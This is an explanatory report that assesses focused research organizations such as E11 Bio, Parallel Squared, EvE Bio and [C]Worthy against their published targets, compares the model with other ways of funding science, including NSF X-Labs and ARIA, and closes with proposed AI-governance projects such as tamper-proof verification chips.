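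| Joining pieces: distance traced before an error, as a share of the maximum | 0.446 | 0.610 |
| Joining pieces: score for wrongly split neurons (lower is better) | 0.144 | 0.057 |
| Joining pieces: score for wrongly merged neurons (lower is better) | 0.010 | 0.029 |

E11's main claim is that software can trace labelled neurons eight times as far before it makes an error. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, attribute this to a gain of about fourfold from adding barcodes, multiplied by a further two- to fourfold gain from joining pieces. The distances in the table support the first gain but show only about a 1.4-fold improvement for the second, which would make the total just over fivefold, still a large gain. The two tests used different regions, so the eightfold figure probably comes from another comparison.

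Barcodes can also help when a slice is damaged or missing. The team reconnected neurons across real gaps a few micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide, but tested wider gaps, up to hundreds of micrometres, only in simulation.

The images have already led to one small discovery. Some hippocampal neurons receive signals through bumpy structures called thorny excrescences, and Park and colleagues found that neighbouring ones tend to be similar in size. The correlation is r = 0.37, so about 14% of the variation in a structure's size is accounted for by the size of its neighbours. E11's announcement gives 0.37 as R², which would make that share 37%.

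#### How close is the hundredfold saving?

The pilot tested accuracy, not cost, but Payne's estimates allow a rough calculation. Suppose a map costs $100 with today's methods, and $95 of that is for proofreading. A hundredfold saving would bring the cost down to $1. Even if everything else were free, proofreading would have to become 95 times cheaper.

If tracing eight times as far means one eighth as many corrections, proofreading would cost about $12. Payne expects light microscopes and more efficient software to cut the cost of the other steps at least tenfold, from $5 to 50 cents or less. The whole map would then cost a little over $12, an eightfold saving, and E11 would need a further twelvefold improvement to reach a hundredfold saving. In October 2025 Payne and colleagues wrote that they saw "a clear path" to the hundredfold saving.

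This calculation favours PRISM because the pilot traced only labelled neurons. Half the cells had no label, and a complete wiring diagram has to include every neuron. E11 proposes to combine the barcodes with a stain that shows the rest of the tissue.

E11 is also behind its own schedule. In December 2024 Payne promised a preprint for early 2025, but it appeared on 28 September. He also planned to increase the volume and the number of barcodes about tenfold each year, to map a whole mouse brain by the end of 2029. Growing from 0.01 to 500 cubic millimetres is a 50,000-fold increase, or 4.7 tenfold steps, so the plan left almost no slack. Two steps would have brought E11 to 1 cubic millimetre by now. It does not appear to have published a volume larger than the pilot, and in November 2026 it was still hiring people to scale up its imaging, according to E11 Bio's *Careers*.

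Other laboratories can order the DNA for the 18 tags from Addgene, a nonprofit supplier, and download the images from E11 Bio's public collection, *E11bio PRISM*. Researchers at the Francis Crick Institute, MIT and the Max Planck Institute helped with the pilot. No laboratory outside this group seems to have published work with PRISM yet.

### Parallel Squared: 27 samples in one run

Most of what happens in a cell depends on its proteins, but biologists often measure RNA instead because it is easier to read from many cells at once. The standard machine for measuring proteins is the mass spectrometer, which separates protein fragments by mass and electric charge. According to McCarty's *How to Scale Proteomics*, a batch can take 30–60 minutes to pass through, and a scientist working around the clock might measure 100 single cells in a day. Convergent funded the reporting for that article.

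The Parallel Squared Technology Institute (PTI) combines two methods to measure 27 samples in one run of a machine. It labels the proteins in each of nine samples with a chemical tag of a slightly different weight, so that the same protein gives nine separate signals. It also sends three of these nine-sample batches into the machine a few minutes apart, a method it calls timePlex. Software uses the weight and arrival time of each signal to identify which sample it came from.

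Marblestone told FAS that FROs had improved the "cost-performance" of protein analysis 27-fold. He did not explain the number, but it almost certainly refers to these 27 samples. If so, it measures samples per run rather than cost.

The saving in money is smaller. Suppose a run costs $100 in machine time and preparing each sample costs $5 (both numbers are invented). A sample measured alone costs $105. If 27 samples share a run, each costs $100 ÷ 27 + $5, or about $8.70. The run measures 27 times as many samples, but the cost per sample falls only about 12-fold. Adding more tags would help less and less, because the cost could never fall below the $5 for preparation. McCarty expects preparation to become PTI's main bottleneck for a similar reason.

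The gain also depends on the comparison:

| PTI's result | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 27 samples per run | One sample per run | 27 times |
| 27 samples per run | Three samples per run, the earlier method from Slavov's laboratory | 9 times |
| More than 500 samples a day | McCarty's figure of about 100 cells a day | At least 5 times |

*Increasing the throughput of sensitive proteomics by plexDIA* describes the three-sample method, which Slavov's university laboratory developed before PTI existed. The method measured about 1,000 proteins in each human cell. Chemists had about a dozen tags for other kinds of protein experiment, but few for this kind, in which the machine breaks up all the molecules it receives instead of selecting one at a time. PTI could spend longer looking for better tags than most university groups could. It first screened 576 compounds, and the best one also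 made protein fragments easier to identify, according to *PSMtags improve peptide sequencing and throughput in sensitive proteomics*. McCarty reports that PTI screened another 10,000 in the first part of 2025.

The staggered batches look less distinctive. In July 2025 *SynchroSep-MS* described another way to run several separations in parallel, apparently developed independently, so someone else might have provided this part of the gain at about the same time.

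Slavov's first target was a tenfold increase in scale by March 2025. PTI met it if the increase is measured from one sample per run, but just missed it if measured from Slavov's own earlier method. His second target is an increase of up to a thousandfold by 2028. Reaching a thousandfold would require another 37-fold gain by the first measure or 111-fold by the second. PTI aims for at least another hundredfold. It has not published a figure for its other launch target, a hundredfold cut in cost.

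By McCarty's numbers, PTI's tenfold gain and a further hundredfold gain would raise the number of cells profiled from 100 a day to 100,000. At that rate, one machine would take over 2,000 years to profile the brain's nearly 100 billion neurons, so his numbers do not support his suggestion that the further gain could allow scientists to profile every cell in the human brain within a few years. PTI's own aim of measuring every type of brain cell as Alzheimer's disease progresses is much more realistic.

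PTI has begun this work with neurons from people who died at different stages of the disease. It hopes to find warning signs that appear before symptoms but has not yet done so. PTI's software is open source, according to Convergent Research's *Parallel Squared Technology Institute*. Neither Convergent nor McCarty names an outside laboratory that uses the 27-sample method.

### EvE Bio: what else a drug acts on

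A drug usually acts on proteins besides its intended target. Some of these "off-target" effects are harmful, and others suggest new uses for an old drug. Companies check for a few well-known dangers, but nobody had tested most approved drugs against most of the likely targets with the same method. Published results come from laboratories that used different methods, and Drug Target Review describes much of the data as fragmented and hard to compare.

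EvE Bio tests a standard set of 1,397 compounds, mostly US-approved drugs, against one human protein after another. EvE Bio's *The Pharmome Map* covers nuclear receptors, G protein-coupled receptors (GPCRs) and kinases, three families of proteins that small-molecule drugs can affect and that laboratories can test in large numbers. EvE first screens the compounds against a protein, then tests the promising ones over a range of doses. It records whether a drug activates or blocks a receptor. When a test uses living cells, EvE also provides data on whether the compound harmed them, because dying cells can give a false signal.

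EvE also publishes negative results, which laboratories looking for new drugs have less reason to publish. These results are important for machine learning because a model trained only on drugs that hit their targets has little basis for predicting which ones won't.

*Mapping off-target effects of small molecule drugs*, a forum post, gives an early count of 56 GPCRs and 29 nuclear receptors. With 1,397 compounds, that makes about 119,000 drug-target combinations. The post and Owl Posting's *Mapping the off-target effects of every FDA-approved drug in existence (EvE Bio)* both put the number of drugs at about 1,600, but EvE's own figure is probably more reliable.

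EvE has since added kinases and more receptors, with new data about every two months. In *Data Release #9 Now Including 7TM G Protein Pathway Data*, mlfearon announced 25 more targets, including the receptor that drugs such as Ozempic activate. The release also tested signalling through G proteins. A GPCR can pass on a signal through these or through another protein, β-arrestin, and some drugs affect one route much more than the other. EvE's earlier GPCR tests measured only β-arrestin, so they could have missed drugs that act mainly through G proteins.

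EvE calls the dataset the largest of its kind, but it is far from complete. Humans have 48 nuclear receptors, and the early count included more than half. Humans also have hundreds of GPCRs, more than 500 kinases and many other proteins that drugs can affect. The best-known dangerous off-target, a heart protein called hERG, is an ion channel, so it falls outside EvE's three families. The tests also cannot show whether a drug reaches a protein in a patient's body at a high enough dose to matter.

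EvE says it has a five-year mission, and Convergent Research's *EvE Bio* dates its start to 2023. Its stated goal is to identify all the unintended targets of small-molecule drugs. Convergent's description gives no number of targets to reach by 2028, so EvE could truthfully report steady progress without anyone knowing whether it was on schedule.

The best-known outside use of EvE's data is in ether0, a chemistry model from the AI laboratory FutureHouse. FutureHouse appears to have used the data for questions about which receptors a molecule binds to, but it is unclear how much this improved the model. FutureHouse is also not a complete outsider, since Rodriques co-founded it. A drug company changing a research decision because of the map would be a stronger sign of demand.

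Companies may have to pay for that use. According to Owl Posting and the forum post, the licence restricts commercial use. EvE Bio lists DrugBank, a drug-information company, as a commercial sponsor. Academics can use the data for free, and businesses could help pay for new releases. But the restriction makes the dataset less of a public good than one that anyone may use for any purpose.

### [C]Worthy: where adding alkalinity removes the most carbon

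Seawater can hold more carbon dioxide when it becomes more alkaline. Companies hope to add alkaline substances to the sea so that it absorbs carbon dioxide from the air, a method called ocean alkalinity enhancement. To sell carbon credits, a company needs to know how much carbon dioxide its project has removed, but the treated water spreads over a huge area, and the change at any one point soon becomes too small to measure.

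[C]Worthy uses ocean simulations to estimate how much carbon dioxide the sea absorbs after alkalinity is added. Each simulation adds alkalinity in one region at one time of year and follows the water for 15 years. The result is an efficiency, which is the number of moles of carbon dioxide absorbed per mole of alkalinity added (moles are a count of molecules or ions).

This number affects how many credits a company earns. For example, one mole of sodium hydroxide, one possible alkaline substance, weighs 40 grams and adds one mole of alkalinity, while a mole of carbon dioxide weighs 44 grams. At an efficiency of 0.8, 1,000 tonnes of sodium hydroxide would remove 1,000 × 0.8 × 44 ÷ 40 = 880 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At 0.6, it would remove 660 tonnes. A company that assumed 0.8 at a site where the true figure was 0.6 would sell a third more credits than it had earned.

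Zhou, Tyka and colleagues published the global maps in *Mapping the global variation in the efficiency of ocean alkalinity enhancement* (*Nature Climate Change*, 2024). They found that the treated water absorbs carbon dioxide in two stages. Absorption is fairly quick while the water stays at the surface, but some of the water sinks before it has finished and absorbs the rest only after currents bring it back up. The speed of both stages varies greatly with latitude.

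A buyer who compared two sites after one year could therefore choose the wrong one. In an invented example, one site reaches 0.5 in the first year and then stops, while another reaches 0.3 in the first year and 0.8 after 15 years. A credit for the second site would have to state how much of the removal had already happened.

The paper has passed peer review, but its efficiencies come from a model, not measurements at sea. Suselj (2025) used a different model to simulate the method in five typical ocean regions and also found that currents and mixing cause large regional differences. This supports the general pattern more than any particular number. A stricter test would compare the two models' curves for the same place and month.

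The atlas also gives little information about what happens after 15 years. *The efficiency and ocean acidification mitigation potential of ocean alkalinity enhancement* (Grosselindemann, Burger and Frölicher, 2026) follows the effects over several centuries and describes the long-term efficiency as uncertain. Global models cannot represent most bays and harbours in detail. The atlas is therefore better for comparing regions than for certifying a single coastal project.

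Anyone can download the data from [C]Worthy's *Ocean Carbon Dioxide Removal Atlas* (2023) or explore it in an online map that CarbonPlan built with the team. A user picks a region and a month, then sees how absorption rises over time. [C]Worthy and CarbonPlan have since used the same approach to map direct ocean removal, which extracts carbon dioxide from seawater so that the water can absorb more from the air. The second map can also show what happens if some of the extracted gas leaks from storage.

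Reusing the approach for a second technology suggests that the original work works as a platform. But CarbonPlan is a partner in the project, so its work is weak evidence of independent demand. Stronger evidence would be a carbon registry requiring these efficiencies, or a company moving a project because of them.

### Cultivarium, Forest Neurotech and Imprint

There is less public evidence on the other early FROs. Marblestone gave FAS a list of successes without naming the FRO behind each one. One item, automated laboratories that test ways to get DNA into little-studied organisms, matches Cultivarium's work. Another, a way to record laboratory procedures so that robots can repeat them, may also be Cultivarium's. He says FROs have published many preprints on such tools, but he doesn't give figures for how many organisms they have made usable or how often the methods succeed. The best measure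 of Cultivarium's progress would be the number of species that an outside laboratory can now engineer by following its protocols.

Marblestone also says that FROs have put new brain-interface devices into human studies with "unprecedented speed and safety", which must mean Forest Neurotech. Getting a device into human studies is an achievement for a team that launched in late 2023, but it is an early one. Marblestone doesn't give the number of participants or any measurement of how well the device reads or changes brain activity. A study of a few people can miss rare problems, so judging safety requires knowing the number of participants and the length of the follow-up.

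Nothing on his list clearly matches Imprint's work on the immune system's memory. Meridial, Echo Labs, Dragonfly and CHI-FRO are too young to judge.

### Targets and results

The table sets the published targets beside the results. E11's dated targets are from December 2024, at least two years after its launch.

| FRO | Target | Due | Achieved so far | Evidence | Outside users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
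| E11 Bio | Publish a preprint on PRISM | Early 2025 | Missed by about half a year | Preprint | Partners in the pilot |
| E11 Bio | Increase volume about tenfold a year | Yearly to 2029 | No larger volume since the pilot | E11's own publications | None evident |
| E11 Bio | Map a mouse brain at a hundredth of the cost | End of 2029 | Tracing up to eight times as far; cost not measured | Preprint and E11's own estimates | None evident |
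| PTI | Increase scale tenfold | March 2025 | 9 or 27 times, depending on the comparison | Preprints and McCarty's article | None evident |
| PTI | Increase scale up to a thousandfold | March 2028 | As above | As above | None evident |
| PTI | Measure proteins in single cells at a hundredth of the cost | No date found | No cost figure published | None | None evident |
| EvE Bio | Identify all unintended targets of small-molecule drugs | 2028 | 1,397 compounds against more than 100 targets | EvE's own dataset | FutureHouse, apparently |
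| [C]Worthy | No numerical target found | None | Global atlas and a second map | Journal paper and public data | CarbonPlan, a partner |

Convergent lists "capability targets" for some FROs, but without numbers or dates. For instance, Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* mentions lowering the cost of reconstructing brain circuits, but not by how much or by when. Detailed milestones may exist in private agreements with donors. If so, the donors can judge progress much better than the scientists the tools are for.

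PTI's targets show that a goal needs more than a number and a date before anyone can check whether it was met. Slavov's tenfold goal had both, but whether PTI met it depends on a starting point he did not specify publicly. A better goal would have been "27 samples in one run by March 2025, with at least 1,000 proteins measured in each cell". Anyone could then have checked whether PTI met the goal and whether PTI had gained speed by measuring fewer proteins.

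The lack of outside users is partly due to how little time has passed. E11 released its full methods only in October 2025, and a laboratory that ordered the DNA that month would still have had to inject mice, wait at least three weeks, image the tissue, analyse it and write a paper. Earlier signs of use should already be available. Addgene knows how many laboratories have ordered E11's DNA, and EvE asks people for contact details before they download its dataset from Hugging Face. If FROs published these counts every year, along with the number of repeat users, outsiders could see which tools were gaining users without waiting for papers.

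## Other ways to fund the same tools, and how to tell which works better

Even if a tool built by an FRO has thousands of users, another kind of organization might have built it just as well for less money. The main alternatives for mid-scale projects are contract-research firms, ARPA programmes, open-ended institutes and the US government's new X-Labs.

| Model | Money needed to start | Who can overrule the team | Risk to staff | Best suited to |
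|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRO | $20–50 million, as much as possible in advance | Its board, parent nonprofit and donors | Low until the term ends | One tool that few will pay for until it exists |
| Contract-research firm | A few million dollars, or less | Each client, on that client's project | High from the start | Many smaller jobs, each with a paying client |
| ARPA programme | Little for the contractors, since the agency pays | The programme manager | Low for people with permanent jobs elsewhere | A goal that several teams can share, with a customer waiting |
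| Open-ended institute | Enough for many years of research | Its own leaders | Low | A broad problem with no obvious route |
| NSF X-Lab | Up to $1.5 million for planning, then up to $50 million a year | NSF, at each review | Moderate, because payment follows results | A new technology that investors may later back |

### Contract-research firms

Eric Gilliam makes the case for contract-research firms in Good Science Project's *A Scrappy Complement to FROs* (2024). His model is Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), the company that built ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. He argues that many of ARPA's early successes depended on exceptional contractors, and that funders who copy the agency's methods overlook this.

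Two MIT professors founded BBN in the 1940s to take on acoustics contracts too complex for their own laboratories. In the late 1950s the firm hired J.C.R. Licklider, who gave up a tenured post at MIT. He wanted computers to respond to people immediately, at a time when most machines processed jobs in batches. BBN bought him a $30,000 computer and then a $150,000 one (about $1.5 million in today's money). He and one of the founders went to Washington to find contracts that would use it.

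One contract paid BBN about $10 million in today's money over three years for a computer system for hospitals. Its engineers had to install terminals, reduce errors and train doctors, which was more than a university group could reasonably take on. Another contract, on the future of libraries, also paid for early work on file systems and on answering users' questions. By the time ARPA wanted a network in the late 1960s, BBN had spent years on similar problems. It delivered the network's first four nodes within a year, on budget.

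Gilliam estimates that such a firm can often start with about a tenth of the money an FRO needs. This would help founders who cannot complete the slow search for donors, but their staff would have much less job security. At $350,000 per person per year, the figure for a typical FRO, eight people would spend a $3 million seed grant in about 13 months. A firm that won no contracts in its first year would have to close. Gilliam advises founders to choose an FRO if they can raise the money.

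Starting such a firm is also awkward, because a philanthropist may not want to give a seed grant until contracts are likely, and a government agency may not want to negotiate with a firm that does not exist yet.

#### One complex chip or many simple ones

Gilliam takes an example from Marblestone, in which neuroscientists need a new kind of microchip. If one complex chip would solve problems across the life sciences, building it is a job for an FRO. If they need many simpler chips, a contract firm would suit them better.

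Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the complex chip costs $40 million and is worth $1 million to each of 200 laboratories. Its total worth is five times its cost, but no laboratory would pay more than a fortieth of that cost, and an unfinished chip is useless. Suppose instead that 20 groups each need a different chip, which costs $2 million and is worth $10 million to that group. The total cost and total worth are the same, but each group has a reason to pay for its own chip, and the firm needs the money for only one chip at a time.

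A contract firm can have trouble funding shared tools. Software that made all 20 chips cheaper to design would help every client, but no single client would want to pay for it. Licklider avoided this problem by choosing contracts that also advanced his own plans. A less determined founder could end up doing whatever clients ask, which Gilliam counts as a failure even if the firm makes money.

#### A university that found a way

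Gilliam's other example weakens the case for FROs. In the 1980s, teams at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) built self-driving vehicles under contract to DARPA. CMU's Robotics Institute hired engineers and project managers on tenure tracks, as it did its best professors. Graduate students still needed their own theses, so managers gave each a component to improve, provided the result plugged into the vehicle. In 1988, one student built a steering system from a neural network. In 1995, a CMU vehicle using this approach crossed the United States, driving itself 98.5% of the way.

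Marblestone complains that university students' need for separate theses breaks up large projects. CMU used that need to divide the work on one machine into theses. This may not work for E11 Bio's brain-mapping system, where every part depends closely on the others. But CMU's example shows that a university can sometimes do this sort of engineering by changing whom it promotes, which is cheaper than founding a new organization.

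### ARPA programmes and open-ended institutes

An ARPA-style agency can work with an FRO by choosing the problem and making the FRO one of its contractors. Convergent Research described its partnership with ARIA this way, as a way to create a team to fill a gap where the agency had nobody to fund.

People who know the new research institutes well disagree about how far ARPA methods can spread. One view is that DARPA succeeded because it had a single, very rich customer, the US military, which had agreed in advance on what it wanted. Without such a customer, an imitator may produce prototypes that nobody buys. Another concern is that giving project leaders a lot of freedom works well when the goal is clear, but in exploratory research they may spend heavily on dead ends.

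FROs also need customers, because the donors who pay for a tool do not usually promise to use it. E11's ideal customer would be a public project to map whole brains, but its leaders would still have to choose E11's method over others. A funder could reduce this risk by asking a likely customer, before the FRO starts, what price and performance would make it adopt the tool.

Open-ended institutes suit problems where nobody yet knows which tool is needed. The Arc Institute, launched in 2021 with ties to Stanford and two University of California campuses, lets its lead scientists choose what to study. Marblestone's example of the board game Go, for which nobody could have drawn up a roadmap, would suit such an institute better than an FRO.

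Interviews with people in and around Arc, Convergent, FutureHouse and two other new institutes, Arcadia Science and Speculative Technologies, revealed two difficulties, the first of which is hiring. Some institutes began by recruiting brilliant scientists who disagreed with their approach. These scientists pursued projects outside the institute's mission and led colleagues to doubt that mission, so the institutes now hire for cultural fit and try to grow slowly. They therefore turn away some very talented people, such as those who want to publish in journals or specialize in one subfield. This could narrow the range of ideas at an institute that is supposed to explore, but it matters less at an FRO, where everyone has to work on the same tool.

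The second difficulty is incentives, because universities reward papers and companies reward profit, and both lead people away from some important work. The new institutes want important results without relying on either reward, but none had found a good substitute. Arcadia, a for-profit company, gives employees shares in the businesses it spins out, which brings back some of the pressure to choose profitable subjects. Several people concluded that many research topics are best left to companies.

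### X-Labs in the United States

Caleb Watney, co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, wants the US government to fund independent laboratories with large, flexible grants. In August 2025 he proposed 25 "X-Labs", each with $10–50 million a year for seven years, according to AIP, a physics organization that reports on science policy. Each laboratory would cost $70–350 million in total, so even the cheapest would exceed the $50 million at the top of Convergent's usual range. Watney argues in the institute's *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* that teams using AI for science need engineers and shared equipment, and often cannot tell at the start which direction will work.

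His proposal divides the awards into categories. In their interview with FAS, Marblestone and Rodriques compared three of them with existing organizations:

- **X01** is for open-ended institutes that gather talent around a broad problem.
- **X02** is for teams that build a well-defined tool or dataset, as FROs do.
- **X03** is for organizations that find, launch and oversee such teams, as Convergent does.

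#### From Tech Labs to X-Labs

In December 2025 NSF announced a similar programme called Tech Labs. It offers $10–50 million a year for each team and up to $1 billion over five years for the whole programme (*NSF Tech Labs*, 2026). Early accounts can seem to conflict because some give the first figure and others the second.

NSF has since renamed the programme X-Labs and, in May 2026, committed $1.5 billion to it over ten years. The total is 50% larger than before, but the annual average has fallen from $200 million to $150 million. That would support 15 teams at $10 million a year each, or three at the maximum of $50 million.

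NSF set out how the money will reach a team:

1. In a planning phase of 9–12 months, a team receives up to $1.5 million. It writes its milestones and a plan for governing itself, along with a small, a medium and a large budget.
2. NSF reviews the plans, meets the team in person or online, and decides whether it should continue.
3. In the main phase, which lasts two to three years, the team can receive up to $50 million a year. Its leaders must normally work on the project full time.
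4. After another review, NSF can renew the award for as long as it thinks the work requires.

This is close to the staged funding that Marblestone and Gamick wanted, but NSF pays only after it has accepted each milestone. A team with a nine-month award of $1.5 million, paid in equal quarterly amounts, would have to find $500,000 before the first payment arrived. Awards also depend on NSF having the money available, so a team has less certainty than an FRO whose donors have already paid.

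#### Would an FRO qualify?

Some existing FROs would not fit NSF's criteria well. NSF expects results beyond papers and datasets, which would count against EvE Bio's map of drugs and targets. It also wants technologies that will be ready for private investment. Rodriques had advised FAS differently, hoping NSF would support work that is open source or far from commercial, because the private sector already does the rest well.

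NSF's rules on independence could also exclude an FRO that remains part of Convergent. A team must control its own spending, hiring and inventions without a parent institution's approval, and the two cannot share a board. Convergent is the legal parent of its FROs and has seats on their boards. A parent can host a team during the planning phase, but the team would probably have to leave before the main phase.

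The rules protect a team inside a university from slow committees, but they would also remove the supervision that Convergent considers one of its main contributions. Marblestone and Rodriques hoped that federal agencies would fund parent organizations as well as teams, along the lines of Watney's X03 category, but NSF's call is open only to teams.

#### Where the programme stands

NSF has announced five topics, from scientific instruments to AI for physical systems. The topic on quantum systems had a deadline of 24 July 2026, with the planning phase due to start in December and the main phase in September 2027. In early December 2026, NSF listed no awards on its X-Labs page.

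The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan also recommended long-term agreements with FROs to speed up AI research and AI-enabled science, as Marblestone and Gamick report. The recommendation came without funding, though X-Labs could now provide some. In *Science A New Golden Age* (July 2026), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy complained that American research had come to depend on "a narrow set of legacy institutions".

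#### The case against X-Labs

According to Pacheco-Torgal (2026), Pierre Azoulay, an MIT economist who studies science funding, argued in *Science* in 2026 that institutes with large block grants would create new hierarchies and concentrate power in people who answer to nobody. He accepts that ordinary grants are bureaucratic and conservative and waste scientists' time. But they let scientists move between institutions and seek money from several sources, and they support graduate students.

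An FRO's fixed term partly addresses this objection, since an organization that closes after five years has little time to become entrenched. The objection applies more to NSF's X-Labs, because NSF can keep renewing them. Neither model addresses the concern about independence. A professor who falls out with a head of department can often take a grant elsewhere, but an engineer who falls out with an FRO's chief executive loses the job and the project.

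Supporters reply that the programme is small. It takes about 2% of NSF's research budget, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026), and the money comes from NSF's technology directorate, so other directorates do not lose research grants. This is a good answer to the fear that X-Labs will replace universities. But the directorate could have spent the $1.5 billion on something else, so supporters also need to show that X-Labs are a better use of it.

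Public access is another open question. NSF requires teams to explain how others will be able to use their technology. But on intellectual property, an official told applicants that there was no "prescribed one-size-fits-all answer", according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*. One X-Lab could therefore give its designs away while another sold exclusive licences.

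### FROs in Britain

Britain has a smaller programme than the United States but has already funded teams. The government's Research Ventures Catalyst held a competition and gave initial support to Bind Research. ARIA paid Convergent to run its residency for founders. Nearly 100 teams applied and five took part. Convergent had aimed for at least one to launch, and two did in April 2026.

Meridial's microscopes should let researchers watch the connections between neurons change. Researchers now often have to infer these changes from removed tissue. Convergent Research calls ARIA's awards to Meridial and Echo Labs "initial", so both teams may have to raise more money later.

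Applicants' ideas had to fit one of ARIA's "opportunity spaces", the broad subjects in which it funds research, such as brain interfaces or programmable plants. One of the five residency teams worked on hardware for governing AI. An FRO that fits has an ARIA programme director who knows the field and funds other groups that might use the tool. That could make it easier to find users than it has been for some American FROs. But ARIA will not hear about an important gap in a subject it has not chosen.

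### Why the record cannot settle the question

The British and American governments have committed money to this model without evidence that it works better than the alternatives, and its inventors do not claim to have any. Rodriques told FAS that the model is "still an experiment, or really many experiments". In the same conversation, Daniel Correa, the chief executive of FAS, said that FROs fill one kind of gap and are not better than other mechanisms in any general sense.

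Most of the published results come from the FROs themselves or from Convergent, and claims can become exaggerated as people repeat them. Marblestone's 27-fold gain in "cost-performance" for protein analysis appears to refer to samples per run rather than cost. By July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists was citing a 27-fold reduction in cost as a reason to support X-Labs.

Convergent also picks its projects after expert review and with a donor already interested. Lean had enthusiastic users and an experienced leader before the FRO existed. A university centre or contract firm might also have done well with the same projects, so a list of successes doesn't show how much is due to the FRO model rather than careful selection.

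Early results can also mislead. Several of the new institutes started with projects that were already mostly complete, so that they could announce an impressive result within months. This is a sensible way to attract staff, but it makes a new institute look faster than it is. The largest benefits of a tool may also take a decade or more to appear. The fall in the cost of DNA sequencing took two decades, and the oldest FROs are only five years old.

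Funders have rarely said how many failures they expect, so a record of failures is hard to interpret. Good Science Project argues that whoever runs a programme should choose a target failure rate in advance, because a programme in which everything succeeds is probably too cautious. If NSF expected half of its X-Labs to fail and only one in ten did, the teams might have been excellent, or NSF might have chosen easy projects. Adam Russell, who now runs X-Labs, has pointed out that even DARPA finds it hard to admit failure.

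### A fair test

Some of these problems would shrink if a funder compared the projects it chose with those it nearly chose. It would need to plan the comparison before making any awards:

1. Reviewers score every proposal, and the funder keeps the scores.
2. The funder pays for the best proposals and rejects the weakest. In between is a group of proposals that reviewers cannot reliably rank, and the funder chooses among these by lottery.
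3. Independent evaluators follow the winners and losers of the lottery for about ten years.
4. For each proposal, they record whether anyone has built the tool, when, at what cost, and how many outside laboratories use it.

The last step has to count tools that other people build. If a company builds the tool that a losing team proposed, the FRO was not necessary to produce it, even though the team got nothing.

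The main obstacle is the number of projects required. Suppose that after ten years researchers are using 60% of the winners' tools and 30% of the losers'. Evaluators would need about 40 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Convergent took five years to launch twelve FROs, and 40 would cost $1.4 billion at $35 million each, nearly the whole X-Labs budget.

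An average could also hide the most important result. One tool as useful as DNA sequencing might be worth more than the other 39 together, and with 40 projects the winners might include such a tool only by luck. Evaluators could partly address this by reporting how many tools had reached modest use and describing the biggest successes separately. They could also look for early signs, such as an outside laboratory assigning its own staff to the tool within three years.

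The lottery would still show only whether funding a project as an FRO is better than turning it down, not whether a contract firm or a university centre could have done more with the same money. To find that out, a funder would have to assign similar problems, such as building 20 new scientific instruments, at random to different kinds of organization with equal budgets. Some scientists would refuse to work in the kind of organization they were assigned. The problems would also have to suit every kind of organization, which would exclude the projects for which FROs should have the clearest advantage.

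A small version of the first test could be run soon. NSF plans to begin choosing quantum teams for the main phase in July 2027. By then every team will have written milestones and budgets to the same instructions, so the teams NSF rejects will be unusually easy to compare with those it funds. ARIA could add the three residency teams that did not launch in April. There would be too few teams to prove much at first, but later rounds could add more. NSF would need to save the scores and get each team's agreement to a follow-up before it announces its decisions, because rejected teams will have little reason to answer questions afterwards.

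## Proposals to build AI alignment and security tools this way

Most proposed FROs for AI safety tools have not yet raised the money to start. Convergent Research lists two of its existing FROs, CHI-FRO and E11 Bio, under artificial intelligence, but both study minds or brains and would help AI safety only indirectly. The more direct proposals are for secure chips and safer software.

| Status | Project | What it would build |
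|---|---|---|
| Funded | CHI-FRO | Computer models of the human mind |
| Funded | E11 Bio | Brain-wiring maps, which might show how social instincts work |
| Under design in 2025, not launched | A team in ARIA's residency | Hardware for governing AI |
| Only proposed | FlexHEG | Chips that can prove how their owners use them |
| Only proposed | The Great Refactor | Safer versions of widely used open-source code |
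| Only proposed | Mathematics for safe AI | Left to applicants, as a theme in ARIA's open call |
| Only proposed | Interpretability tools | Tools that explain AI behaviour, an entry in the Gap Map |

Marblestone also linked a project called Oath Tech to Convergent in August 2026. It is not in the table because its design, funding and legal form are unclear.

### Chips that can prove how they were used

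In The Launch Sequence, a collection published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple propose that AI chips produce evidence about the work they do. They compare AI today with the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers could not check how far a car had travelled. An AI company can publish a good safety-test result, but its customers cannot tell whether the company tested the model they are using. To check this, an outside auditor usually needs the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), which are the company's most valuable secret.

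Their design is called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It adds a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip and seals both inside an enclosure that detects tampering. An interlock gives this processor control over the data going into and out of the chip. A safety test might work like this:

1. The developer and an outside evaluator agree on a test program.
2. The developer loads the model in encrypted form. Only the guarantee processor can decrypt it, so the evaluator never sees the weights.
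3. The chip runs the test while the guarantee processor checks that nobody has altered the program or the model.
4. The processor signs a statement that a model with a particular digital fingerprint passed. The secret key for the signature exists only inside that chip.
5. When a customer later uses the model, the processor can sign another statement that the fingerprint is the same.

If someone opens the enclosure, the device wipes its secrets and disables the chip.

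The same hardware could enforce a limit on how much computation a developer uses to train a model, but the chips would have to work together. Suppose the limit is 5 × 10²⁵ operations and each chip performs 10¹⁵ a second. In 100 days, one chip performs about 9 × 10²¹ operations, far below the limit, but 10,000 chips perform about 9 × 10²⁵ and exceed it. The guarantee processors would therefore have to exchange signed counts of operations and identify which chips are training the same model.

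Software alone could do some of this. For example, a zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data. But Ammann and Dalrymple say that such proofs still require far too much computation for use with AI, and that ordinary monitoring software is easy to defeat if the underlying hardware is not secure.

#### Why they suggest an FRO

Ammann and Dalrymple estimate that the work would take three years and about $30 million, enough for 29 people at a typical FRO's annual cost of $350,000 per person. The team would produce a prototype that works in realistic conditions. Chip companies would then turn it into a product using open specifications.

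They argue that no company has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives to build the prototype, and that companies acting alone would miss the data centres being built in the next few years. They also reject a scattered set of academic grants. They would accept either a DARPA-style programme, which could have competing teams try several designs, or an FRO, which could move faster with everyone in one organization.

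The choice between competing teams and a single team depends on what is most likely to go wrong. If nobody knows which enclosure can resist a drill and still let out the chip's heat, competing teams could test several. If each part works but the parts are hard to combine, a single team has the advantage.

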